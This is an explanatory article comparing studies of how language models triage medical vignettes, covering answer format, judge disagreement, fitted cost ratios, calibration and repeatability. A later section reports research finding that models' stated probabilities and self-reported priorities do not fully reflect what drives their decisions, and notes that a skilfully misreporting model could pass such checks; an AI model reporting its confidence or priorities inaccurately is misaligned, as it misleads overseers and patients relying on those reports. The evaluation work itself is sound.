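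Three models went from nearly always failing to never failing, so the format can completely change the result on a given case. This doesn't show that letter answers usually make models look worse, because the asthma scenario accounted for most of the missed emergencies. When models do badly on a case with letter answers, their results have a lot of room to improve in any other format.

The first study had other weaknesses as a replication. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and some were quite different from the originals. For example, the patient with ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, which made the condition much easier to recognise than in the original study's early case. The ordinary-message condition removed both the letters and the background instructions to the model, so the researchers couldn't tell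 which change had raised accuracy. They also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region.

### The original cases in four formats

The second study fixes several of these problems. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 original vignettes in the reference condition, in four formats. A language model rewrote each vignette in a patient's words without adding or removing facts. A physician then compared the rewrites with the originals and had eight rewrites replaced, four because they made the case sound less urgent.

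| Patient's message | Answer | Acceptable level, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free-text answers did slightly worse than letter answers overall and much worse on emergencies. The researchers now say their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage does not hold in general. The asthma result also reversed. Given only the symptoms, the models sent the original asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text responses to the rewritten prompt.

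Overall accuracy differs by less than six points between the formats, while emergency under-triage ranges from 17% to 50%. Only four of the 60 vignettes are clear emergencies, so even a large change in how models handle them barely affects the average. The emergency rates are also imprecise because they are based on so few cases.

When the judges scored a free-text reply to an emergency too low, the score was always C. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically said that the case looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. For asthma without measurements, the models advised going to urgent care or the emergency department within hours.

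The scale jumps from "within 24–48 hours" to "the emergency department now", with no level for "today", so a judge has to round same-day advice up or down. The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed, but they still scored some replies very differently. With the answer rules removed from the original message, one judge classified 1 of 6 replies about ketoacidosis without measurements as recommending the emergency department, and the other classified 5 of 6 that way. Across all four emergency vignettes in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to the first judge and 25% according to the second.

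A physician read 24 of the replies, most of them chosen because they were hard to score. Of the 23 that received a usable rating, the physician rated 20 as safe. On re-reading the 15 most disputed replies, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but chose an appropriate level within the original study's accepted range for only 6. The physician also disagreed that the asthma case was a clear emergency. This is the opinion of one doctor, who co-wrote the replication, against that of three who co-wrote the original study. A larger independent panel could settle whether level C is acceptable for the asthma patient, which would affect 28 of the 33 original misses.

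Fraile Navarro and colleagues have a stronger argument about the symptoms-only vignettes. The original researchers made these by deleting the measurements but keeping the same correct answer. Someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes can normally check their glucose, so a vignette without a reading describes an unusual patient, and it is sensible to tell that patient to check.

At one point, the replication claims that identical advice scores as C in free text and D as a letter, but its limitations section is more careful. The models wrote a new reply in each format, so they may have recommended something less urgent in prose. Researchers could test whether the advice or the scoring differed by giving each free-text reply back to the model that wrote it and asking which letter it corresponds to. If the model usually chose D for replies that the judges scored C, the problem would be in the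 scoring.

Instructions matter as well as the answer format. In a small extra test, the researchers told models to think like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0%, higher than any model in the four main formats. This result comes from a single run, but a difference of several points would reorder most rankings of these models.

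### Other systems with the original prompt

The format can't be the whole reason that ChatGPT Health did so badly, because other systems mostly didn't fail in the same way when they got the same prompt, with the same letters and rules. For the asthma attack with measurements, ChatGPT Health missed 13 of 16. The six models in the replication answered the original prompt for that vignette 12 times in the reference condition and chose the emergency department every time.

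Fraile Navarro and colleagues compare their models' 17% with a figure of 25% for ChatGPT Health, which missed one of the four emergencies in the reference condition. This comparison unduly favors ChatGPT Health, because the reference condition happened to be the only one of the 16 in which it sent the asthma patient without measurements to hospital. The original 52% is a better estimate of its error rate on these four vignettes, though not on emergencies in general.

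One possible explanation is the model behind the service, which the original study's log lists as a version of GPT-5-mini. In AcuityBench, GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% of clear cases when it had to choose a letter, the highest rate among the eight proprietary models. This evidence is only suggestive, because a consumer product adds its own instructions and settings to a model.

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison. The researchers gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. At least two of them had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

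| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Stay-at-home cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on clear cases, when it gave a level | 66.2% | 71.3% |
| Responses without a level | None reported | 65 of 960 |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies and over-triaged only slightly more of the people who could stay at home. All its misses were in vignettes without measurements. Remarks from family or friends did not significantly change its answers. These results are further evidence that the choice of system matters a great deal even when the format stays the same, although they come from the same two emergency scenarios.

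The accuracy figures are harder to compare because OpenEvidence sometimes declined to choose a level, despite being told to. It did this only for patients with mild problems and no measurements. Its 71.3% accuracy leaves out 31 such responses to clear cases. If they counted as wrong, its accuracy would be about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's. But Jia and colleagues sensibly treat these responses as a separate category, because asking for more evidence isn't the same as giving bad advice.

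### Letters and conversation in AcuityBench

AcuityBench has far more cases, which makes it better for showing what usually happens. It isn't entirely independent of the original study, since it includes Ramaswamy's vignettes and Linzmayer has published with him. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models the same 527 clear cases in two formats. The models chose a letter in the first format and replied as they would in a conversation in the second, where GPT-4.1 judged how urgent the advice was.

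For all 12 models, conversation reduced over-triage and increased under-triage. These four show the range of effects on accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy: letter | Accuracy: conversation | Over-triage: letter | Over-triage: conversation | Under-triage: letter | Under-triage: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 71.9% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
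| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 78.0% | 25.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 61.9% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 is equally accurate in both formats, but its under-triage rate more than doubles in conversation, as if the model had a higher threshold for calling something an emergency. A researcher who compared only accuracy would conclude that the format makes no difference to this model.

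When a model's answers in the two formats differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In conversation, models often began by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care, and only later mentioned the signs that would justify going to the emergency department. This style suits people with minor problems, and conversational answers were more accurate than letter answers for levels A and B but less accurate for C and D.

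Part of the disagreement between the studies can come from the mix of cases. Half of AcuityBench's clear cases are emergencies, so giving less urgent advice greatly lowers a model's accuracy there. In a test with mostly minor complaints, the same advice could raise accuracy. The letter formats also differ. AcuityBench defines D as needing the resources of an emergency department, while the original ChatGPT Health prompt gives only a short label for each letter.

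But the results mostly agree if we set aside the first replication's asthma case. Like AcuityBench, the second replication, which used the original vignettes, suggests that models miss more emergencies when they answer in prose. The asthma case is still an exception, so nobody can correct a letter-based result by adding a fixed number of points. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also cite their work on small open models, in which internal features linked to medical concepts were active while the models read a case in either format but inactive when they chose a letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model answers more than how it reads the case, though it doesn't show which answer is better.

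### How to score a hedged reply

In the second replication, about 60% of the free-text replies made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Both figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts. Neither AcuityBench's judge nor the replication's judges had a good way to score such replies.

AcuityBench's instructions to its judge define D as a clear and direct referral to emergency care, and C as advice with no referral to emergency care. A reply such as "see someone today, but go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" fits neither definition. The judge has to decide which part is the main recommendation, and a reply that begins with the milder option will tend to get a C.

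Linzmayer and colleagues checked the judge by having two of the authors label 132 replies with the same instructions. The judge agreed with one of them on 75% of the replies and with the other on 84%, while the two people agreed with each other on 73%. These figures exclude replies that either rater in a pair found unclear. The judge did not consistently rate replies as less urgent than the people did, so a biased judge probably doesn't explain the increase in under-triage. But one author marked 15 replies as unclear and the other marked only one, which suggests that the task is poorly defined. None of these checks measured what patients would do after reading the replies, which determines whether the advice is dangerous.

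One improvement would be to give unclear replies their own category. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of newer models on respiratory questions, does something similar by counting replies with no explicit recommendation separately. These made up from 1.3% of replies for ChatGPT-5.5 to 4.0% for Grok 4.1. Under-triage of high-risk cases was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each under-triage rate comes from 50 responses, but so few replies lacked a recommendation that the way of counting them could hardly have changed the results much.

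Researchers could judge conditional advice by working out where a patient who followed it would end up. The ketoacidosis vignettes come in pairs, and measurements missing from one version are given in the other. The patient's glucose is 320 mg/dL. One reply in the replication tells the patient to go to the emergency department if glucose is above 250, so a patient who checked would go straight away. A judge who looked only at the opening recommendation would score that reply as a missed emergency. If the reply had mentioned only glucose and set the limit at 400, the patient would have seen a doctor that day instead of going to the emergency department, which would be a missed emergency by the original study's standard. This method would therefore also reveal advice that sounds cautious but sets the wrong conditions.

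Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend going further by letting the model ask questions. The test's designers would write the patient's answers in advance, so that every model got the same facts, and would score only the final advice. They call this the most important experiment still missing from the research, including their own. It would be fairer to a model that asks good questions than making it choose a letter, and it would also expose a model that asks for a glucose reading and then ignores the answer.

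Scripted patients would still be easier to help than real ones. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out important details or misunderstood the first reply, and the model sometimes focused on a single term or gave different advice for similar symptoms. This supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' view that tidy vignettes can make a system look better than it would be in use. But it doesn't show that 52% is a lower bound for ChatGPT Health, because that figure depends heavily on one asthma case.

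## Separating what a model knows from what it prioritises

ChatGPT Health missed 52% of the emergencies in its first published test. A system could get that result by failing to recognise emergencies, or by recognising them but requiring too much certainty before sending anyone to hospital. These two faults can produce the same error rate but need different remedies.

Suppose two systems each assess 100 patients, of whom 10 are emergencies. Each system refers a patient to the emergency department if it puts the probability of an emergency above 50%.

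| Stated probability | System A: emergencies | System A: others | System B: emergencies | System B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 20% to 50% | 2 | 36 | 5 | 9 |
| Below 20% | 3 | 45 | 0 | 72 |

Both systems miss five of the ten emergencies and refer 9 of the other 90 patients unnecessarily. If the referral threshold drops to 20%, System B finds the other five emergencies with 9 more false alarms, while System A finds only two more with 36 more false alarms. System A needs better medical judgment or more information about the patients. System B already ranks patients well, so a lower threshold would eliminate its misses, while more medical training might not change them at all.

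### Recovering a cost ratio from decisions

We can tell these systems apart by their probabilities, but not by their decisions alone. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate the two kinds of failure without access to a model's internals. The paper applies its method to the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study in four steps.

1. Ask for a probability. The model reads a patient's message and gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the patient needs emergency care now. The question doesn't mention costs.
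2. Ask for a decision. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, the model reads the same message and answers yes or no to going to the emergency department immediately.
3. Fit the cost ratio. The researchers fit a curve showing how often the model says yes at each stated probability. The point where yes and no are equally likely is the model's threshold, which implies a cost ratio. A model that switches from no to yes at about 20% behaves as if a miss were 4 times as bad as a false alarm.
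4. State a ratio. The researchers put the cost of each error in the prompt, collect new decisions and fit the ratio again. If the model follows the instruction, the fitted ratio matches the stated one.

The third step doesn't need a right answer for any patient, because it compares the model's decisions only with the model's own probabilities. The fourth step used seven ratios, with a miss counted as 100, 10, 5, 1, 1/5, 1/10 or 1/100 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT (5.4 and 5-mini), Claude (Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash). They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations.

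### How well the models ranked patients

To check the probabilities against the truth, the researchers reduced the four urgency levels to two, emergency or not. They excluded the 384 of the 960 cases in which the physicians had accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Of the remaining 576 cases, 64 were emergencies.

This set adds 96 responses to the 480 in the original study's clear-case set. The added responses are edge cases between two of the lower levels, which cause no difficulty here because neither level is an emergency. The two analyses also define errors differently. Telling someone who could stay at home to see a doctor next week is over-triage in the original study but correct under the two-level definition. The original study counted 119 over-triaged responses, while in the new analysis ChatGPT Health has a false-alarm rate of about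 10%, or roughly 50 responses.

The areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, so the models almost always gave an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency. Yamin and colleagues infer that the models differ mostly in their priorities and much less in their diagnostic ability.

The evidence for this is weaker than 576 independent cases would provide. The 64 emergencies are variations on the same four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes as before, and the other 512 cases are variations on 32 vignettes. If the variations make little difference, the area under the curve depends on only 128 pairs of vignettes, and a value of 0.95 means that about six of those pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

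A second analysis used 1,248 cases, including textbook emergencies and the cases excluded from the first, which it counted as emergencies. The models at high reasoning had areas of 0.88 to 0.94 in this analysis. Some of that drop probably comes from the labels, since the original physicians thought many of these "emergencies" could wait a day.

### How far a threshold explains ChatGPT Health's misses

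When the prompt stated no priorities, ChatGPT Health found 48% of the emergencies, while the three other models in the main comparison found 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the product's under-triage comes from an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, that missing an emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies found rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

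That is encouraging, but a lower threshold normally brings more false alarms too. An improvement with no extra false alarms suggests that the starting point was worse than it could have been using the model's probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge in their first caveat. The product lay below GPT-5-mini's curve, so a simple threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have found more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. A high threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation.

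The original results point the same way. ChatGPT Health sent about 50 people to the emergency department unnecessarily while telling 28 of 32 asthma patients that they could wait. No threshold produces that pattern if the asthma patients rank above those 50 people. Either the product ranked them lower, or it wasn't applying one threshold consistently. (It is also possible that the asthma patients could wait, as a physician who worked on the replication believed.)

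The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers could not ask ChatGPT Health for probabilities because the version in the original study is no longer available, so they placed its error rates on the curve of a model without the product's own instructions and safeguards. They justify using GPT-5-mini by showing that its decisions agreed with the product's more often than any other model's did. The answer format also differed, since the product chose among four levels, including "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", while the models in the new test could say only yes or no. A system that is unsure between the two highest levels can compromise in the four-level format but not when it must answer yes or no.

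Across the 18 configurations, the default ratios varied considerably with the model and the amount of reasoning, but they all favoured avoiding missed emergencies, moderately to strongly. So GPT-5-mini, when asked directly, did not appear to put more weight on unnecessary referrals than on misses. If the product did, the preference may have come from its instructions or the answer format.

### Probabilities that are wrong but useful

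The researchers also found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, which makes the fitted ratios harder to interpret. Suppose a model refers every patient it gives more than a 20% chance of being an emergency. Its fitted ratio is 4, which sounds cautious. But if half of the patients at a stated 20% are really emergencies, the model is turning away people whose true risk is just under 50%, which is what someone would do if they thought the two errors were equally bad. A fitted ratio describes how a model acts on its own probabilities, which reflects how it treats patients only if those probabilities are right.

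Yamin and colleagues suggest a practical way round this. A hospital reviews a sample of its own cases, decides how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and picks the threshold on the model's probabilities that would have done the least total harm in that sample. For a model that states half the true risk, this gives half the usual threshold, or about 4.5% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital can apply that threshold itself, or tell the model that a miss is 21 times as bad, which is the ratio a 4.5% threshold implies. Either method sends the right patients to hospital, even though the model's stated probabilities are still wrong.

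Choosing a threshold this way works only if the model ranks patients well and its errors stay stable, so the hospital has to refit the threshold from time to time. The sample also has to resemble the patients the hospital will see. Emergencies made up 11% of the cases in the first analysis and 51% in the second, and thresholds fitted to such different mixtures can't both suit the same hospital. The researchers' charts mark the best threshold for each model, but they chose and judged those thresholds on the same cases, so the thresholds would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

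In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline hard questions. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. For penalties of 10 points or more, the researchers also tried replacing the models' choices with a rule that answered only when the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify the risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09.

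All ten models in the comparison improved, but they still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The rule used their stated confidence without adjusting it, and they were badly overconfident. A threshold fitted to reviewed answers would have been higher, and for some models it might have meant never answering.

### Telling a model what errors cost

Stating the costs in the prompt is easier than running a separate rule, if the model complies. In the triage study, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the stated ratio without reasoning. The two Claude models always adjusted in the right direction, but too little, especially when the prompt stated an extreme ratio such as 100. Giving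 the threshold ("decide yes if that probability is at least 0.09") instead of the costs worked about equally well.

Yamin and colleagues describe their instructions as ordinary language of the kind a clinical service might use, but the prompt they print is more technical. It lists the cost of each error as a number, tells the model that it has "decision analysis training", and asks it to minimise the expected cost. A hospital that instead writes "please err on the side of caution" may get a different result.

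Other tests of stated costs have gone less well. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four model configurations on diagnosis tasks in which they could also defer the decision. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but some stopped short and others overshot. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings with high reasoning and a quarter with minimal reasoning.

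Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models barely responded. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and explicitly telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to decline a question if their confidence was below a stated threshold. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already declining half the time at a threshold of 46%.

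Models may have done better at triage because yes and no are both ordinary answers to a triage question, whereas declining to answer is not an ordinary response. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep habit of answering. The tests also used different models and wording, so we can't be sure this explains the difference. Anyone who plans to rely on a stated ratio needs to test it with the exact model, reasoning level and prompt that patients will get.

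### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric emergencies

If unsuitable thresholds are common, they should also appear when researchers have the models' chosen urgency levels but no probabilities. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) looked for them in psychiatry, where there is often no blood test or scan to settle how urgent a case is.

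Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk to the patient's children. GPT-5.4 then wrote four vignettes for each combination, one per urgency level: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours, and immediate emergency care. One of the psychiatrists checked all 112 vignettes, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages from patients or relatives.

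The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time rating the case one level too low. The other 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20% right. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, a pattern that three of them show. We would expect this if they were operating at different points on similar trade-off curves.

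| Share correct | Routine | Within a week | Within 24–48 hours | Emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 7% | 25% | 100% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| Grok-4 | 68% | 48% | 75% | 96% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 found every emergency but also called three-quarters of the 24–48-hour cases emergencies. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly all of the 24–48-hour cases right but missed a fifth of the emergencies. Much of this difference could disappear if both models used the same threshold between the top two urgency levels.

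Weilnhammer and colleagues measured how well each chatbot ranked the patients, regardless of the labels it used. The rank correlation with the intended levels (1 would be perfect) was similar for all the chatbots, from 0.79 to 0.87. Their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and had little to do with how well they ranked patients.

They then looked for the best way to relabel each chatbot's answers without changing their order of urgency, for example by reading its "within a week" as "routine" and its "within 24–48 hours" as "within a week". They chose the relabelling using answers to the original messages and applied it to answers to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written from the same vignettes. Average accuracy for the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51% to 68%, and none found fewer emergencies.

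The researchers caution that this doesn't show the relabelling would work for new patients. The test had equal numbers of patients at each level, and a service with mostly routine patients might need a different relabelling. Memorising the vignettes is a smaller worry, because there are only 35 ways to relabel four levels without reversing any of them. Relabelling also can't separate patients who got the same label. GPT-5.4 gave most of the 24–48-hour patients the same label as the emergencies, and only a finer measure, such as a probability, could separate the two groups. The chatbots' confidence ratings didn't help, because 96% of them were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

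Some of the over-triage may also come from the answer key, since a chatbot's threshold for urgency can appear too low if the people who wrote the key set theirs too high. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50, and they often chose a more urgent level than the designers had intended. On the vignettes where at least 75% of the clinicians agreed, the over-triage rate was 36% by the designers' labels and 23% by the clinicians'. Over-triage still made up 85% of errors by the clinicians' labels, compared with 97% in the main result.

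The missed emergencies look less like a threshold problem. They came from only 9 of the 28 emergency vignettes, and Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the 23 misses. In the vignette that chatbots missed most often, someone with severe panic had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Seven of the 15 chatbots recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours, typically because the person had no suicidal plan or psychosis. They recognised the deterioration but seem not to have counted it as an emergency in its own right. This is a gap in their knowledge of psychiatric emergencies, and lowering the threshold for every patient would be a clumsy way to fix it.

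One miss fits neither explanation. A patient had tried to force entry with a hunting knife, and Llama 4 Maverick described the patient as an immediate risk but then recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

Fitting a cost ratio assumes that a model bases its decisions on the probability it outputs. If the model outputs a plausible probability when asked but decides on some other basis, the fitted ratio would summarise two unrelated behaviours.

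Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The first checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses to make its decision. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only one group. If the model is using only the stated probability, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If the disease is more common in the diagnosed group, the model was using information that the stated probability left out.

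All four model configurations failed this test on all four diagnosis tasks. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by only about 5% or 6% on average for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Rounding may explain part of this, since a model that reports 30% for anything between 25% and 35% leaves out some of the information it has.

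The second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one clearly violated this rule. So the probabilities are incomplete but still meaningful. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes its stated probability, because one that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass.

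Kumaran and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished high from low confidence in Gemma 3 27B, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. The model declined 67% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence, so confidence does affect whether it answers. The researchers measured confidence in two ways, from the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers and from what it said when asked how sure it was. The two measures correlated only weakly, at 0.3 to 0.4 across the four models, and each helped to predict when a model would decline. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects only part of what it acts on when it answers or declines.

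A model can also contain information that its answer does not reflect. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from the internal activity of three small open models as they read the vignettes. The classifier separated emergencies from other cases with an area under the curve of 0.95 to 1.00, whether the model was about to answer with a letter or in prose. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. This is consistent with a model recognising an emergency and still giving the wrong answer. However, a classifier trained on the right answers may find information that the model never uses.

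The most serious difficulty is that knowledge and priorities don't stay separate when researchers change one of them. In the diagnosis study with the option to defer, Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt to see how better information would change decisions. The fitted costs changed too, and the models became less inclined to defer. This happened even when the added number was the model's own earlier estimate, which gave it no new information. So the fitted ratio depends on the prompt as well as the model.

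The fitted ratios still predict models' decisions better than the ratios the models gave when asked, which tended to exaggerate how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. Combined with the models' stated probabilities, the self-reported ratios predicted between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while the fitted ratios predicted between 61% and 82%. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted ratios, because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was only about one percentage point. Even so, a developer who wants to know a model's priorities should look at its decisions, because asking the model isn't reliable.

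Small errors in the stated probabilities matter less. When the researchers added random noise that shifted these probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical fitted ratio moved by at most 2.5%. However, this test does not cover a model whose stated probabilities consistently differ from the ones it uses.

### Reporting the curve or the default

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a model's whole trade-off curve, instead of judging it at a single default setting, and test whether it reaches the points it is told to reach. Otherwise a model that ranks patients well and follows instructions can look dangerous because its default is unsuitable, and one that ignores instructions can look safe because its default happens to match what the evaluators wanted.

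Most people only see a model's default behaviour. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight doesn't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it tells them to wait until tomorrow, they don't benefit from the better advice it would have given had they said a miss was ten times as bad. The curve can also make a product look better than it is. It shows what a perfectly applied threshold could achieve with the model's probabilities, and ChatGPT Health did worse than that.

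Which result matters more depends on who can change the threshold. A hospital choosing a model for its own triage system can set the threshold, so it needs the curve and the points the model actually reached when told to. For a consumer product, the error rates at the default are the main result, and evaluators should measure them in the finished product, since the answer format, reasoning level and hidden instructions can all change the default. In that case, the curve mainly helps the developer decide whether to retrain the model or adjust its threshold. Both results fit on one chart, with the default marked as a point.

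Yamin and colleagues also propose that a system with no stated priorities should ask for them or use a published default that puts safety first. Asking makes sense when the user is a hospital. A frightened patient is unlikely to have a cost ratio in mind, and the choice also affects the other people in the waiting room, so a published default is better for the public. Developers could then state the ratio their product is meant to follow, and evaluators could check whether its decisions match.

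## Repeatability, sample size and what a report should state

A model's error rates can change when someone runs the same test again. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the same message can produce "go to hospital" one day and "see your doctor this week" the next. Researchers use the word "reliability" for at least three different properties:

- Repeatability is how often the model gives the same answer to exactly the same message.
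- Reproducibility is how often the answer stays the same when the wording or the settings change in ways that shouldn't matter.
- Precision is how close the measured error rate is likely to be to the true rate for cases of that kind.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. One that tells everybody to stay at home is perfectly repeatable, even if its advice harms many people. Running four vignettes a thousand times each would measure repeatability very well but reveal little about how the system would handle other patients.

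### Bolts, inspectors and repeated measurements

Manufacturers commonly test measuring tools with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. Suppose three inspectors each measure the same ten bolts twice with the same gauge. Their readings will vary because the bolts differ in size, the inspectors hold the gauge differently, and the same inspector gets a slightly different reading the second time. The study splits the total variation among these three sources. If the bolts account for nearly all of it, the gauge is good enough to sort bolts by size.

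Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, applied this method to GPT-4 in September 2023. Written cases took the place of the bolts, and prompts took the place of the inspectors. The researchers combined 391 simulated casualties with nine prompts that physicians had written independently, and ran each combination ten times. They asked for a START colour and numbered the answers from 1 (red) to 4 (black). The calculation goes roughly like this:

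1. For each casualty and prompt, subtract the lowest of the ten answers from the highest. The average of these ranges gives a standard deviation for repetition.
2. Compare the answers to the same casualty under different prompts, which gives a standard deviation for prompts.
3. Square both standard deviations to get variances, and divide each by the total variance.

| Source of variation | Factory | Triage test | Standard deviation, in levels | Share of variance |
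|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Bolts | 391 casualties | | 81% |
| Prompts | Inspectors | 9 prompts | 0.09 | 4% |
| Repetition | Second reading | 10 runs | 0.17 | 14% |

GPT-4 was very inconsistent, even though the shares for prompts and repetition look small. It gave the same colour all ten times in only 49% of the 3,519 combinations. In 99 of them, the ten answers included both red and black, so the same casualty could have been treated first or left to die. Only 27 of the 391 casualties got the same colour in all 90 answers.

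The 4% for prompts is just as misleading. With nine prompts and a standard deviation of 0.09 levels, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.27 levels, enough to change the colour of one casualty in four. Accuracy ranged from 47% with the worst prompt to 72% with the best.

Franc and colleagues cite guidelines that call a gauge adequate for general use if repetition and inspectors together contribute less than 10% of the variation, and inadequate if they contribute more than 30%. Manufacturers normally apply these limits to standard deviations, and GPT-4's figure on that measure is about 43%, well into the inadequate range. The 18% in the paper is a share of variance, and GPT-4 would be acceptable for low-risk uses if the limits were applied to that figure. Franc and colleagues therefore had stronger grounds for concluding that GPT-4 was not good enough than their percentages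 provide.

A share of variance also depends on how much the cases differ. If the test had included only red and yellow casualties, the cases would have varied less, and the same inconsistency would have made up a larger share of the variance. The percentage of cases in which the answer changes is easier to understand, though it too depends on the cases, specifically on how many are borderline.

The main advantage of a gauge study is that it doesn't need a reference standard. If a model gives the same casualty two different colours, at least one is wrong, unless the casualty is an edge case. But consistent answers can also be wrong. The prompt with the most consistent answers was only 54% accurate, the second-lowest accuracy of the nine prompts.

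### Repeatability in newer models

Newer models seem much more consistent. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 vignettes to six chatbots three times in August 2026. The chatbots replied in free text, and two urologists sorted the replies into emergency department, outpatient appointment or home. All three replies fell into the same category for 78% of vignettes with Claude Opus 4.8, 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% with Ant Afu, a Chinese health chatbot.

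Those figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 49%, partly because three runs are more likely to all agree than ten. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but ten runs only 35% of the time. A report needs to state the number of runs with any figure for exact agreement.

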